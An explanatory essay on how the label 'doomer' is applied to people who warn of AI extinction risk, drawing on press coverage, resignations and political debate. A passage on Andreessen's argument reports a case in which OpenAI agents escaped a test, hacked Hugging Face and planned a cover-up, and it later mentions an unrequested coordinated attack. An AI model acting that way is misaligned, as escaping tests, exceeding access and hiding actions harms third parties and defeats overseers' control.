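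Roose gave the word a third meaning in July. After he spent time at Anthropic, *The New York Times* published his report under the headline "Inside the White-Hot Center of A.I. Doomerism". He wrote that "dread was a dominant theme" of his conversations there (reproduced in Willison, 2023). He compared himself to a food writer who visits a trendy restaurant and finds that the kitchen staff only want to talk about food poisoning.

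The staff were still cooking, though. An EA Forum post, *NY Times feature on Anthropic*, includes long extracts in which Roose asks why a company so worried about powerful AI doesn't simply stop building it. (The EA Forum is a discussion site for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good and were among the first to worry about AI.) Amodei gave him three reasons:

- Researchers need powerful models in order to study how to make them safe.
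- Some of the discoveries that make models more dangerous also make them easier to control.
- If everyone with a conscience refused to build AI, only people without one would be left to do it.

Roose found the last of these less convincing, comparing it to the argument that only a good guy with a gun can stop a bad guy with one. But nobody who believed doom was inevitable would give any of the three. Ben Mann, an Anthropic co-founder, told Roose that he was "actually not too concerned", because the company knew what could go wrong and had built many protections. Mann worked at what the headline called the white-hot center of doomerism, but he didn't sound like a doomer in any of the older senses.

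Roose ended his article by writing, "Maybe tech could use a little more doomerism". He argued that founders who had worried more about how people might misuse their products could have prevented some of the previous decade's problems, such as election interference. He used the word to mean taking precautions because something might go badly wrong. Fifteen months earlier, the LessWrong commenter had used it to mean nearly the opposite, an attitude that would make people stop trying.

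Other names were still in use. *AI Risks* (2023), an October essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, called the faction "the Doomsayers". The Decoder, a trade news site, also used that word in its headline *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn*, but switched to "AI doomers" in the article. The article reports LeCun's view that pessimists "get depressed and give up", and says the Google researcher François Chollet had heard from people who no longer saved for retirement because they expected AI to kill them. LeCun also complained in it that a small number of well-funded radicals were influencing governments. He was probably describing different people in the two complaints, since people who have given up don't usually lobby.

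### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. The company said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Axios' *The culture clash behind OpenAI's CEO firing* (2023) reported the next day that the six directors appeared to have split, with Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, on one side and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, on the other. Sutskever was deeply concerned about the dangers of advanced AI, and Axios thought he might have persuaded the three outside directors that Altman was moving too fast.

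This was a guess, and the first reports mostly presented it as one. Fortune (2023) wrote on 18 November that the exact cause was still unclear, but that one early theory connected it to a "schism between 'accelerationists' and the 'doomers'" in the AI industry. The next day, *The Economist* made the schism the main subject of an article, available to Australian readers as *Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split in the tech world*. *The Economist* also acknowledged that the board's reasons were unclear, but in a copy it dated 19 November, the line under the original headline reads "Doomers and boomers are fighting for AI dominance".

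*The Economist* defined doomers as people who believe that AI, "left unchecked", poses an existential risk to humanity, and who therefore want stricter regulation. Boomers play down the fear of an apocalypse and stress how much AI could speed up progress. Amodei was among the worriers. Microsoft and other large firms worried about safety too, but were "not as doomery". In the original meme, "boomer" had come before "doomer", but here the order was reversed.

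The article also described a commercial difference. Doomers had entered the AI race early, had more money and kept their models proprietary, while boomers tended to be smaller firms that were catching up and preferred open-source software. On this account, strict rules might suit the doomers' businesses as well as their beliefs. But the descriptions of beliefs and businesses don't fit the same people. Ruth, the researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and wants licenses for large models, has the beliefs of a doomer in *The Economist*'s sense, but she has no AI company and nothing to gain from keeping competitors out.

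Altman is even harder to classify. OpenAI was the clearest example of an early mover with a proprietary model, and he had signed the extinction statement and asked Congress for regulation. By most of *The Economist*'s tests he was a doomer. Yet the crisis could only be a fight between doomers and boomers if Altman, whom the board had fired, was a boomer or close to one, so *The Economist* said he seemed to sympathize with both groups. In April Weiss-Blatt had listed him first among her examples of AI doomers, and seven months later journalists were asking whether the doomers had got rid of him. Altman's position had changed much less than the group people compared him with.

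The frame spread quickly. On 20 November the South Korean newspaper The Asia Business Daily repeated *The Economist*'s distinction in *Altman Dismissal Crisis as Result of Culture War*. TechCrunch, which covers start-ups, published an explainer during the crisis. A commentary from the University of Edinburgh put "Boomers vs Doomers" in a heading, while The Independent used the more cautious "Rise of the doomers?" in a feature on accelerationists. The Australian news site Crikey observed that commentators, with little information about the firing, had relied on context and "jemmied" the story into a fight between technology's optimists and its doomers.

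Crikey's explanation seems right to me as far as the first few days go, since almost nobody outside the boardroom knew what had happened.

Outsiders could not have told whether the directors were arguing about honesty or about extinction, and the debate about extinction already had two sides. Readers who first saw the word "doomer" that week learned it as the name of one side in a corporate fight, before any director had publicly explained the vote.

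The main uses from April 2022 to November 2023 are listed below by kind of outlet.

| Kind of outlet | Date | Who used the word | What it referred to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | April 2022 | LessWrong commenters | Giving up because the odds look hopeless |
| Social media | By mid-April 2023 | LeCun, on Twitter | People whose warnings he compared to an apocalyptic religion |
| Trade press | Mid-April 2023 | Weiss-Blatt, in Techdirt | People who invent extinction scenarios and profit from the fear |
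| National press | 2 June 2023 | *The Atlantic*, in the headline of Wong's article | AI executives' warnings about their own products |
| National press | July 2023 | Roose, in *The New York Times* | Anxiety and caution among people who build AI |
| National press | 18 November 2023 | Fortune | The side opposed to accelerationists in the AI industry |
| National press | 19 November 2023 | The Economist | People who see an existential risk in unchecked AI and want stricter rules |

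### How common did the word become?

These examples show that the word moved from a forum to national newspapers in under two years, but not how common it was. Nobody seems to have published a count of "doomer" in AI coverage for the period, and the large studies of AI news measure other things.

In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analyzed millions of newspaper articles and Twitter posts about AI from 2018 to 2024 and interviewed 57 AI professionals. Their software represents each text as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then looks for components that recur across many texts. It can group an article about "existential risk" with one about "doomers" because the two have similar subjects, even if they share few words. This helps identify what people argue about, and one of the three main debates the study found was whether to slow AI development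 down or speed it up. But because the software groups texts by meaning rather than wording, it doesn't reveal which names people called each other.

Anthis and colleagues also describe a study by Gilardi and colleagues, who examined the volume and tone of AI news. They proposed four narratives, which center on existential risk, the accelerationist case for speed, more immediate risks to society, and a balance of risks. The number of stories about existential risk would be a poor measure of how often the press used the word "doomer". A newspaper could report the extinction statement at length without calling anyone a doomer, and Weiss-Blatt used the word throughout an article that dismissed the risk.

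People often date a new expression with Google Trends, which shows how frequently users search for a term relative to its own peak. Someone who searches for "doomer" may want the 4chan cartoon, climate news or a "doomer" playlist of slowed-down music. Searching for "AI doomer" avoids most of that confusion but misses articles that mention AI in one sentence and doomers in the next.

A database of news stories would come closer, but the 2023 articles show how it could mislead. Newspapers in other countries reprinted both Roose's report on accelerationists and *The Economist*'s on OpenAI, so a simple count would include each more than once. Wong's article had two titles, only one of which would turn up in a search of headlines. A total would also count Roose's recommendation of "a little more doomerism" and Weiss-Blatt's attack on it without distinguishing between them.

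## How journalists decide whom to call a doomer

Reporters seldom explain why they call one worried person a doomer and another a researcher, so readers have to infer the reasons, mostly by comparing articles. Headlines complicate the comparison because editors write them at most newspapers and magazines. Some articles use "doomer" only in the headline, so the reporter may not have chosen the word.

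### What stylebooks and editors advise

Many newsrooms settle questions of wording with the Associated Press (AP) Stylebook, which doesn't appear to have an entry for "doomer". Meir announced the AP's first guidance on AI, with ten key terms, in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*. The 58th edition expanded the chapter in May 2026, and *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) lists "AI agent", "AI slop" and "vibe coding" among the additions. AP's *AI*, a published selection of entries, defines terms from "algorithm" to "training data" and also omits "doomer". Neither list covers the whole chapter, so an entry may exist, and Reuters and The Guardian have their own guides, which may differ.

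The AP tells journalists to avoid the term "vibe coding" (slang for using AI tools to help write software) outside quotations and to use clearer language. The same advice would suit "doomer" quite well, but few publications print the word only when quoting someone and otherwise say what the person believes.

The AP advises journalists covering claims about AGI to "consider the source and their motivations". Some editors already do this by habit. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who reports on the subcultures of the AI industry, told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that when she writes about what AI can do, her editors almost always ask, "But isn't it just marketing?" She thinks the press has "PTSD from the crypto era", when promises to change the world mostly came to nothing and fraud was common, and that its suspicion has itself become a bias.

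Sun's remedy is to talk to every tribe with a stake in a question, including companies, academics, policy specialists, both political parties and independent experts. If many of them agree, as they do about AI's risks to cybersecurity, the claim probably isn't hype. This helps less with extinction, because the tribes disagree about it, and a reporter who has interviewed them all still has to decide what to call the most fearful people.

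Sun was talking about claims about what AI can do, and she didn't say that her editors had ever asked for the word "doomer". The idea that the same suspicion affects labels is only an inference. But an editor who thinks a warning may be a sales pitch has some reason to prefer a label that distances the publication from the speaker.

### Why a high estimate isn't enough

Four articles discuss enough people to show who gets called a doomer and who doesn't. Marantz (2024) portrayed the AI safety scene around Berkeley for The New Yorker in *O.K., Doomer*. Kaste (2025) reported from the Bay Area for NPR, the American public radio network, in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*. Wong wrote *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* for The Atlantic in August 2025. In December 2025, MIT Technology Review published Garrison Lovely's "The AI doomers feel undeterred",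 and Lovely reprinted its opening in his newsletter as *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*.

| Person | What the writer reports | What the writer calls the person | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonathan Liu | p(doom) of about 50% | Founder of a company | Kaste |
| James Miller | Expects AI to end civilization, probably within a few years | Economist and "AI doomer" | Kaste |
| Katja Grace | p(doom) between 10% and 90% | Host of meetups for "doomers and the doomer-curious" | Marantz |
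| Lina Khan | p(doom) of 15% | Former head of the Federal Trade Commission | Wong |
| Nate Soares | Thinks time has run out for technical safeguards | One of the "AI doomers" | Wong |
| Stuart Russell | Thinks companies can't expect far more powerful AI to be safe | "A prominent AI researcher" | Wong |
| Stuart Russell | Says the case for concern "isn't about imminence" | One of the people he groups as doomers | Lovely |

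Liu is the oddest case, because Kaste didn't call him a doomer even though his high estimate of the risk and his fatalism about it would fit most senses of the word. They met at an evening in San Francisco where developers show new apps to possible investors. Liu had built an AI agent that swiped through a dating app for its users, until the app started banning them. He hoped superintelligence would bring a utopia in which nobody has to work. When Kaste asked for his p(doom), he said it was around 50%, and that he was smiling "because there's nothing we can do about it". Kaste called this a "strange mix of optimism and fatalism".

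Kaste did use the label for Miller, who teaches at Smith College in Massachusetts and studies the race to build AI as a problem in game theory. Miller has a potentially fatal brain condition and has put off a risky operation to correct it, Kaste said, "because he's an AI doomer". Miller reasons that a superhuman AI will probably end civilization within a few years, in which case the surgery gains him little. If he is very lucky, he thinks, the AI will spare everyone and offer a safer treatment.

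Miller didn't give Kaste a number, and like Liu he doubted that anyone would stop the race. But he had changed his life because of what he expected, while Liu was still building apps and attending demo nights. Kaste doesn't explain his choice of word, but "doomer" may have seemed natural for someone who lives as though the danger is real.

Journalists also seem less likely to call people doomers if they hold high office or run a large company. Wong gave Khan's estimate of 15% without calling her a doomer, and described Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, who signed the extinction statement, as perhaps the three most influential people in the industry. In February 2024 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Amodei put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%, and introduced him as someone who had raised $7.3 billion. Grace, whose range also begins at 10%, runs research at a small nonprofit,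 and Marantz made her the central figure of an article headlined "O.K., Doomer".

### The company people keep

Marantz identified doomers largely by whom they knew. Grace cooked dinner for friends who asked each other for their p(doom). Many of them lived in group houses, and some had worked together, dated each other, or both. Marantz called this "the doomer scene" and used weaker forms of the label for people and groups on its edges, writing that the investor Peter Thiel had been "doomer-curious" and that "doomer-affiliated" think tanks had advised the White House.

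Marantz defined "doomer" only in a joke, writing that pessimists are called safetyists or decelerationists, or "when they're feeling especially panicky, A.I. doomers". By that definition, Grace's label would change with her mood. He called Hinton and Bengio "evangelical decelerationists", although Bengio had told him he worried that the chance of catastrophe might be 10%, which is within Grace's range. The two scientists probably got a different name because they were already famous when they came to the subject and weren't part of the Berkeley scene.

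The magazine's subheading divided the field into those who wanted to build AI faster and those who "want to pull the plug". Grace fits neither description very well. She had written a blog post of more than ten thousand words about whether to slow AI down, and Marantz reported with some amusement that it concluded, "I could go either way".

The article's subjects noticed the emphasis on their social lives. Covarrubias (2024), in *Among the A.I. Doomsayers*, recommended the article to the EA Forum as "surprisingly good" and thought it honest, balanced and even funny. Paul Crowley, a cryptographer who had been at one of Grace's dinners, was more critical. According to Covarrubias, he was mostly concerned that the article focused on the people interviewed instead of their ideas. Marantz did quote Crowley's summary of the main argument, that people are building machines that might become vastly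 smarter than humans and that this seems dangerous. But he gave much more space to tofu, cuddling and polyamory, so a reader would learn more about how doomers live than about why they are worried.

### Alarm, and the demand to stop

Wong paid more attention to how people sounded. He wrote that Soares, the president of MIRI, and Dan Hendrycks, the head of the Center for AI Safety, had issued warnings "with rather dramatic flourish", and that in 2025 the doomers were "tilting closer and closer to a sort of fatalism". They were "more panicked—and harder to dismiss", according to the article's subheading, which is preserved in a bibliographic record.

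Wong's evidence for the fatalism came largely from Soares, who told him "We've run out of time". But Soares was talking about technical safeguards. He told Kaste that he had spent about ten years trying to work out how to make AI go well, that this had been going poorly, and that people should now stop "going over the cliff edge". He and Yudkowsky had written a book to persuade them. Soares may have given up on his own field, and "fatalism" is accurate about the research, but it is misleading about Soares himself, because someone who publishes a book asking the world to change course hasn't given up on it.

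Both reporters applied the word to people who wanted a halt. Kaste's introduction said that some "AI Doomers" thought it was "time to hit the brakes", and Soares's demand was about as strong as possible. But Wong didn't apply the word to everyone who wanted AI regulated. Russell complained to him that "your hairdresser has to deal with more regulation" than an AI company does, and Wong still introduced him as a researcher. Four months later Lovely included Russell among the doomers. Russell had been warning about AI for years, so the difference more likely lies in how the two writers used the word. Wong was writing about people who had become more panicked, while Lovely wanted to know whether a whole movement had lost confidence.

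Lovely defined doomers broadly, as a small, influential community of researchers, scientists and policy experts who believe that AI "could get so good it could be bad" for humanity. This definition includes anyone who takes the risk seriously, whatever their tone, so he could group Hinton, Bengio and the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner with Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of a scenario in which AI might wipe out humanity within a few years.

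### Quotation marks and other forms of distance

A writer can signal that "doomer" is someone else's word. In its February 2024 column, Axios wrote of "what he calls the 'doomers'", referring to Marc Andreessen, a technology investor who wants AI developed without limits. Readers could tell that the word came from an opponent of the people it described. Several paragraphs later, the columnists used the term as their own, asking an OpenAI vice president about "the doomer view" without quotation marks or any mention of Andreessen.

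Journalists also write that people "are known as" doomers. Ethan Zuckerman's Prospect article *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence* (Berkman Klein Center, 2024) used this wording, with the label in quotation marks, for thinkers on OpenAI's board who believed AI could destroy humanity. The phrase is neutral in tone but leaves out who calls them that. It could be their friends, their enemies or other journalists, and readers would judge the fairness of the word differently in each case.

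NPR's practice varied within one story. On its website, the headline used doomers without quotation marks, and the introduction used "AI Doomers" with them. Kaste then said the word on air without adding a phrase such as "so-called" or "as critics call them", which a broadcaster needs to signal distance because listeners can't hear quotation marks.

Lovely distanced himself from the label more fully. After introducing the doomers, he wrote that many of them would sooner call themselves "advocates for AI safety" than doomsayers. He thus let readers know that the name came from outside the group. But he mentioned the preferred name only once and used "doomer" throughout, as in "the doomer crowd" and "the doomers' case".

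Some of this can be traced to Lovely himself rather than an editor. MIT Technology Review had invited him to contribute to a series on correcting hype about AI and whether AI had disappointed people, and his feature turned into a collection of interviews. The magazine's editors may have written its headline, but the headline in his own newsletter also has "Doomers" in it, so he was evidently willing to use the word where he had control over it. He doesn't say why, but "It's a weird time to be an AI doomer" is a livelier first sentence than one about advocates for AI safety.

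He interviewed 20 people, and those he quotes in the opening objected to claims about their views, not to being called doomers. Russell rejected the idea that the doomers' case depended on AGI arriving soon. Kokotajlo was angry with White House officials who had announced that events had refuted the doomers, and he called their posts "deranged and/or dishonest".

Replacing "doomer" with "AI safety advocate" wouldn't please everyone either. Soares finds the name Lovely's interviewees prefer too mild. When Kaste mentioned researchers who focus on AI safety, Soares told him, "I would not call it AI safety", explaining that safety is for seat belts and that nobody discusses car safety while the car is heading for a cliff. A reporter could avoid both problems by writing that Soares thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone and wants companies to stop trying to build it, but that is too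 long for a headline.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" in a race toward superintelligence. Within days the post had more than 100 million views. Fortune's article, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), uses the word "doomer" only in its headline. Lichtenberg called the resignation "at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement" from leading AI companies since 2023.

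The headline also asks why "so many others" had attracted less attention, which makes the earlier episodes doomer moments too. They don't have much in common with the popular idea of a doomer:

- Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in May 2023, put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%.
- Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 amid disputes over how much priority to give safety.
- Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI the same month, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His post had 6.1 million views.
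- Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", which about a million people saw in the first two days.
- In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development.

Only Hinton's entry includes a p(doom), and Leike's complaint could have come from someone worried about ordinary product safety. The July signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, who were still building the technology. In each episode, someone inside the industry warned the public about the technology, and that was the cue for the label in Fortune's headline.

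Axios covered the same story without the label. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) began by reporting that "AI researchers shook the world" when they acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. This is almost as dramatic as Fortune's version, so a publication can write an alarming story and still call the people researchers. However, "non-zero" is too vague, because it would include one chance in a billion, while Evan Hubinger, who publicly backed Coxon, had said more than 10%.

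The political response also suggests that journalists don't call people doomers just for being alarmed. Lichtenberg reported that Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and that Senator Bernie Sanders had been working on a bill to pause AI development, but he called neither of them a doomer. He noted that a cascade of public attention can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't make him more credible than Hinton. Lichtenberg came closer to the headline's tone only in his last lines, where he mentioned "the much-hyped AI apocalypse".

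Many readers of Coxon's post had the same reaction as Sun's editors. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, Goedecke, a software engineer, reported that some people took the post for publicity for regulation, self-promotion, or a way to raise AI companies' share prices. Others thought that anyone who really believed AI might kill everyone would do more than post about it, such as bomb data centers. Goedecke replied that many AI researchers do believe it and that people have been writing about it since the mid-2000s.

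Other articles do the opposite, with a respectful term in the headline and the label in the text. In *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*, published by the technology news site Futurism, Tangermann repeated The Atlantic's report that Soares and others weren't putting money aside because they expected AI to kill everyone first. They are "experts" in the headline and "AI doomers" in the text, where Tangermann defined doomers as people who fear losing their jobs to AI as well as falling prey to it. "Experts" probably made the better headline because readers wouldn't be surprised that doomers expect AI to kill everyone.

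### Who won the midterms?

On 6 November 2026, three days after the US midterm elections, Politico Magazine ran a headline crediting "AI doomers" with a victory and a subheading that named the winners as "safety hawks, populists, and child-safety advocates". Jeff Jarvis, a longtime critic of the news media, thought the subheading was right and the headline "terribly wrong" (*A glossary for AI cultists vs. us*, 2026). He argued that the real doomers are AI insiders who say their own technology could doom humankind and that they should therefore have "unfettered control" over it. By his account, Politico had credited the victory to the bad guys, who had lost.

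The winners are fairly well documented. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) sorted the groups that spent money on the election by their beliefs and backers. Her AI safety faction comes closest to Politico's "safety hawks". Its members believe advanced AI could be catastrophic and want binding rules for the leading companies, which makes them doomers in the broad sense that Lovely used. Her AI populists think the problem is "who controls AI, not the technology". Their money came from technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors, and their platform does not require a belief in extinction from AI.

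Child-safety advocates have different concerns. Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that favors caution, told the news site Transformer, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that critics of AI have "two big buckets" of worries: one for existential threats and other long-term risks, and one for acute harms, such as chatbots that exploit children or worsen a mental health crisis. In its headline, Politico described both with a name that fits the first.

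The results make the headline look worse, because the AI safety groups, which had the best claim to be doomers among the winners Politico named, did less well than the populists. According to Gage, all 11 candidates whom the populist groups opposed lost. The Democrats whom the AI safety groups supported won, but their Republicans mostly lost. Gage warns against reading too much into this, since most of the populists' targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

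Voters also decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and 40 went against the industry. These votes are poor evidence that people fear extinction, because people can vote against a data center over their electricity bills without having any opinion about superintelligence. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Lichtenberg cited in September, 77% of respondents were worried that data centers would raise their electricity rates.

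Jarvis was right that "AI doomers" misdescribes most of the winners, but his own definition is less accurate. Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind the main AI safety groups, and Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also contributed. He runs an AI company and warns that AI could destroy humanity, so he meets half of Jarvis's description, and he was on the winning side in several races. But the groups he funded campaigned for binding rules on companies like his, which people who want unfettered control would not do. Jarvis might answer that insiders mean something different by "regulation", as he says they do by "safety". That could be true of some of them, but he would have to show it from the rules they propose.

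Jarvis's definition doesn't fit his own leading example either. He calls Yudkowsky the "primary prophet" of doomerism, then correctly says that Yudkowsky wants everyone to stop building AI until they are ready. Yudkowsky has no AI company for anyone to hand over control of. Jarvis seems to have grouped executives who warn about their products with outsiders who want those products banned, which is much like the grouping he objected to in Politico.

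He also blamed the headline on AI insiders who deliberately "skew the language" to confuse the public. There is no direct evidence of how Politico chose it. A simpler explanation is that an editor wanted a short, surprising headline and saw the irony in a victory for doomers, who are supposed to expect the worst.

Other publications covered the same election without using "doomers" in their headlines. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) focused on the campaign groups and their money. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, named data centers, AI and "tech oligarchs" as the losers, and the people united against them as the winners. He also cited an analysis that found Democrats in more than 130 races running advertisements against technology companies or data centers. For TIME, Chow (2026) chose "backlash" in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026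 Midterms*, a word that covers safety hawks, populists and worried parents. It is about as short as "doomers" but doesn't imply that any of them expect the end of the world.

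## How accelerationists and AI ethics critics use the word

Accelerationists and AI ethics critics both use "doomer" against people who warn of human extinction from AI. Accelerationists mean that these people would hold back progress, while ethics critics mean that they believe the AI industry's own claims about how powerful its products will become.

Ruth is the researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and wants licenses for large models. Accelerationists consider her a doomer because of the licenses, and AI ethics critics do because of the 10% estimate. Her colleague wants the same licenses because of fraud and cyberattacks, and thinks extinction is very unlikely. Many accelerationists still consider this colleague a doomer, but an ethics critic would probably see an ally.

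### Andreessen's doomers

Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, one of the best-known accelerationist attacks, on 6 June 2023, a week after the extinction statement. He called the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity the "first and original AI doomer risk". He also used "doomer" for people who fear that AI will spread hate speech and misinformation, and for people who expect it to cause mass unemployment. He applied the word to AI ethicists as well as AI safety experts, writing that both "are paid to be doomers".

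Some readers saw the word used only in its broad sense. Gordon (2023), in *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*, covered the essay for Fortune under a headline in which Andreessen attacked "doomers". The article is mostly about content moderation. Its example of a "doomer" myth is the worry about hate speech and misinformation, and it doesn't mention extinction.

That October Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which doesn't contain the word "doomer" but has the same targets. He listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the names for what he saw as a six-decade campaign against technology. He also wrote that people will die if AI is slowed down, and that deaths are "a form of murder" if they could have been prevented by an AI that was stopped from existing.

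This is the strongest moral argument accelerationists have, and it depends on how much a delay would lower the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent every one of those deaths, a five-year delay would lead to 300 million deaths. But there are about 8 billion people, so a delay that lowered the chance of extinction by four percentage points would save 320 million lives in expectation, even ignoring future generations. Anyone who thinks a pause would lower the risk by that much can accept Andreessen's premise and still want the pause. Andreessen doesn't think it would, because he thinks the risk is already close to zero.

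His first reason was that AI is math and code that people own and control, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. His second was that the people who fear it can't name a test that would prove them wrong. The second complaint is partly fair, since nobody can check a forecast of extinction in advance and learn from the result. But people can check other predictions of the theory sooner, such as that AI systems will evade restrictions and hide what they have done. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, describes a case from that summer in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents got out of a test, hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and planned a cover-up on message boards they had built for themselves. The agents didn't need to be alive to do this, and the episode is awkward for an argument that relies on people staying in control, though it doesn't show that AI will kill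 anyone.

Andreessen also borrowed an idea from economists who study reform movements. Baptists supported Prohibition because they sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining society, and bootleggers profited from it by selling alcohol illegally. In his account of AI, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe in the risk, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want rules that keep out competitors. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the law Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, which its supporters hoped would tame the biggest banks. Those banks are now much larger. Andreessen noted that this can happen even when the Baptists are right. The pattern is a good reason to look closely at who drafts an AI law, but it isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

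The rest of Andreessen's case is about the doomers' character. He described them as an apocalypse cult whose members had "whipped themselves into a frenzy". The critic Alan Jacobs sees no plausible way that AI could kill us all, but in notes on a copy of Andreessen's essay he objected that shouting about cults doesn't answer whether it will.

### "The Doomer narratives were wrong"

David Sacks brought the accelerationist usage into government. On 9 August 2025, as the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, he posted on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios reported the post the next day in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, agreed, calling the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*.

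Sacks's post is more careful than its most quoted line. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces it in full and endorses it. Sacks wrote that doomers had predicted the leading AI model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. By August 2025 that hadn't happened. The top models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and different models were becoming good at different things. Sacks welcomed this because he feared a merger of corporate and state power more than a rogue machine, and competition among five American companies made such a merger harder. He added that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

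This was reasonable evidence against a sudden takeoff by one company, but much weaker evidence against the views of everyone Sacks might call a doomer, because many of them don't expect a single winner. Some fear the competition itself, so a race among five companies worries them. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, complained of such a race.

Most of the people Lovely interviewed now expected dangerous systems to arrive slightly later than they had a year earlier, but they stood by their case. One, Jeffrey Ladish, thanked God for the extra time. Helen Toner thought that AGI at any point in the next 30 years would justify having many people work on the problem. If a forecaster moves a date from 2028 to 2032, Sacks can fairly say that the earlier date looks wrong, but the change doesn't show that the danger has gone.

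Part of Sacks's post also now looks wrong. He wrote that AI models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives and needed heavy prompting and people to check their output at every step. A year later, OpenAI explained how its agents had coordinated an attack that nobody had asked for.

Sacks's complaint soon shifted to national strength, and in January 2026 he warned that pessimism could make the United States lose the AI race. Fortune (2026), reporting the warning, defined the "so-called AI doomer mindset" as the view that unconstrained AI will eventually be a net negative for humanity. That definition is so broad that it includes someone who expects AI to make most people poorer and lonelier but to kill nobody.

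### A billion dollars of pessimism

In November 2025, Sacks blamed the pessimism on a "Doomer Industrial Complex," a network of organizations that, he said, a few billionaires had paid to frighten the public. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had published the seven-part definition of a doomer two years earlier. According to Roytburg, Weiss-Blatt mapped hundreds of groups that favor strict regulation or a halt, and traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors. They included the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Moskovitz's organization, Open Philanthropy, gave the most.

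The funding is a legitimate subject, because readers of a policy report should know who paid for it and a movement with a few large donors may look more popular than it is. But Sacks also claimed that this money had turned Americans against AI. His evidence was a poll in which 83% of respondents in China and 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many other ways for the poll to show that the funding caused the gap.

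Open Philanthropy replied that it saw enormous potential in AI as well as unprecedented risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made a more damaging point when he told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job loss, which are "not the ones the billionaires talk about". If the donors' money had shaped public opinion, people would presumably be worrying about extinction instead. Adelstein also said that wealthy people agreeing that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it".

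### Jensen Huang and the cost of gloom

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, told the *No Priors* podcast that "very well-respected people" had done a lot of damage by painting "a doomer narrative, end of the world narrative, science fiction narrative". Tom's Guide's *'People have painted a doomer narrative'* interpreted this as mainly about predictions of unemployment. But Huang also mentioned the end of the world, so he seems to have meant both that and unemployment.

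Huang argues that gloom is self-defeating. When 90% of the messaging is pessimistic, he said, it scares people away from investments that would make AI "safer, more functional, more productive", according to Slashdot's *Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'* (2026). Michael Mann said much the same about climate doomists, arguing that they discourage the work that would prevent the disaster. The comparison helps Huang only if more investment makes AI safer overall. Spending on testing and security probably does, but spending on larger models may make AI less safe, and someone who fears those models would be pleased to see investors hesitate.

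Huang has an obvious interest in the matter. The first reader comment on Slashdot paraphrased his remarks as "It's not helpful to me to deny me more money." Huang, in turn, said the chief executives involved were "obviously" advocating for themselves. By May 2026 he was more generous, saying in another interview that people who warn of an AI apocalypse are trying to be helpful but that their predictions will backfire (Ma, 2026).

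### Status in Silicon Valley

In June 2026, Jasmine Sun told Qureshi that some accelerationists had turned "doomer" into "this slur almost" against anyone who wants to slow down or regulate technology. She thinks the insult works because many people in Silicon Valley believe that only technological progress has ever made life better. To them, someone willing to interrupt it must be pessimistic and passive, the sort of person who would have stopped the Industrial Revolution and would still be a peasant on a farm.

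Sun was most concerned about the effect on careers. Few people can build or study advanced AI, so the career choices of the young ones matter a great deal. If caution is "doomery" and low-status, she said, "very impressionable young people" will stay out of a field they would otherwise have entered. The podcast's summary of the interview goes further, calling "doomer" Silicon Valley's "lowest-status label" and contrasting doomers with founders admired for start-ups with slogans such as "Cheat on everything".

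This is one reporter's observation. Sun spends a lot of time with AI researchers and has interviewed many of them off the record, so she is well placed to notice a change in how they behave. But she gave no figures for how many people had avoided safety work, or how many did so because of the word rather than because another job paid better. According to the summary, technical safety research seems less affected, partly because pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have raised the alarm.

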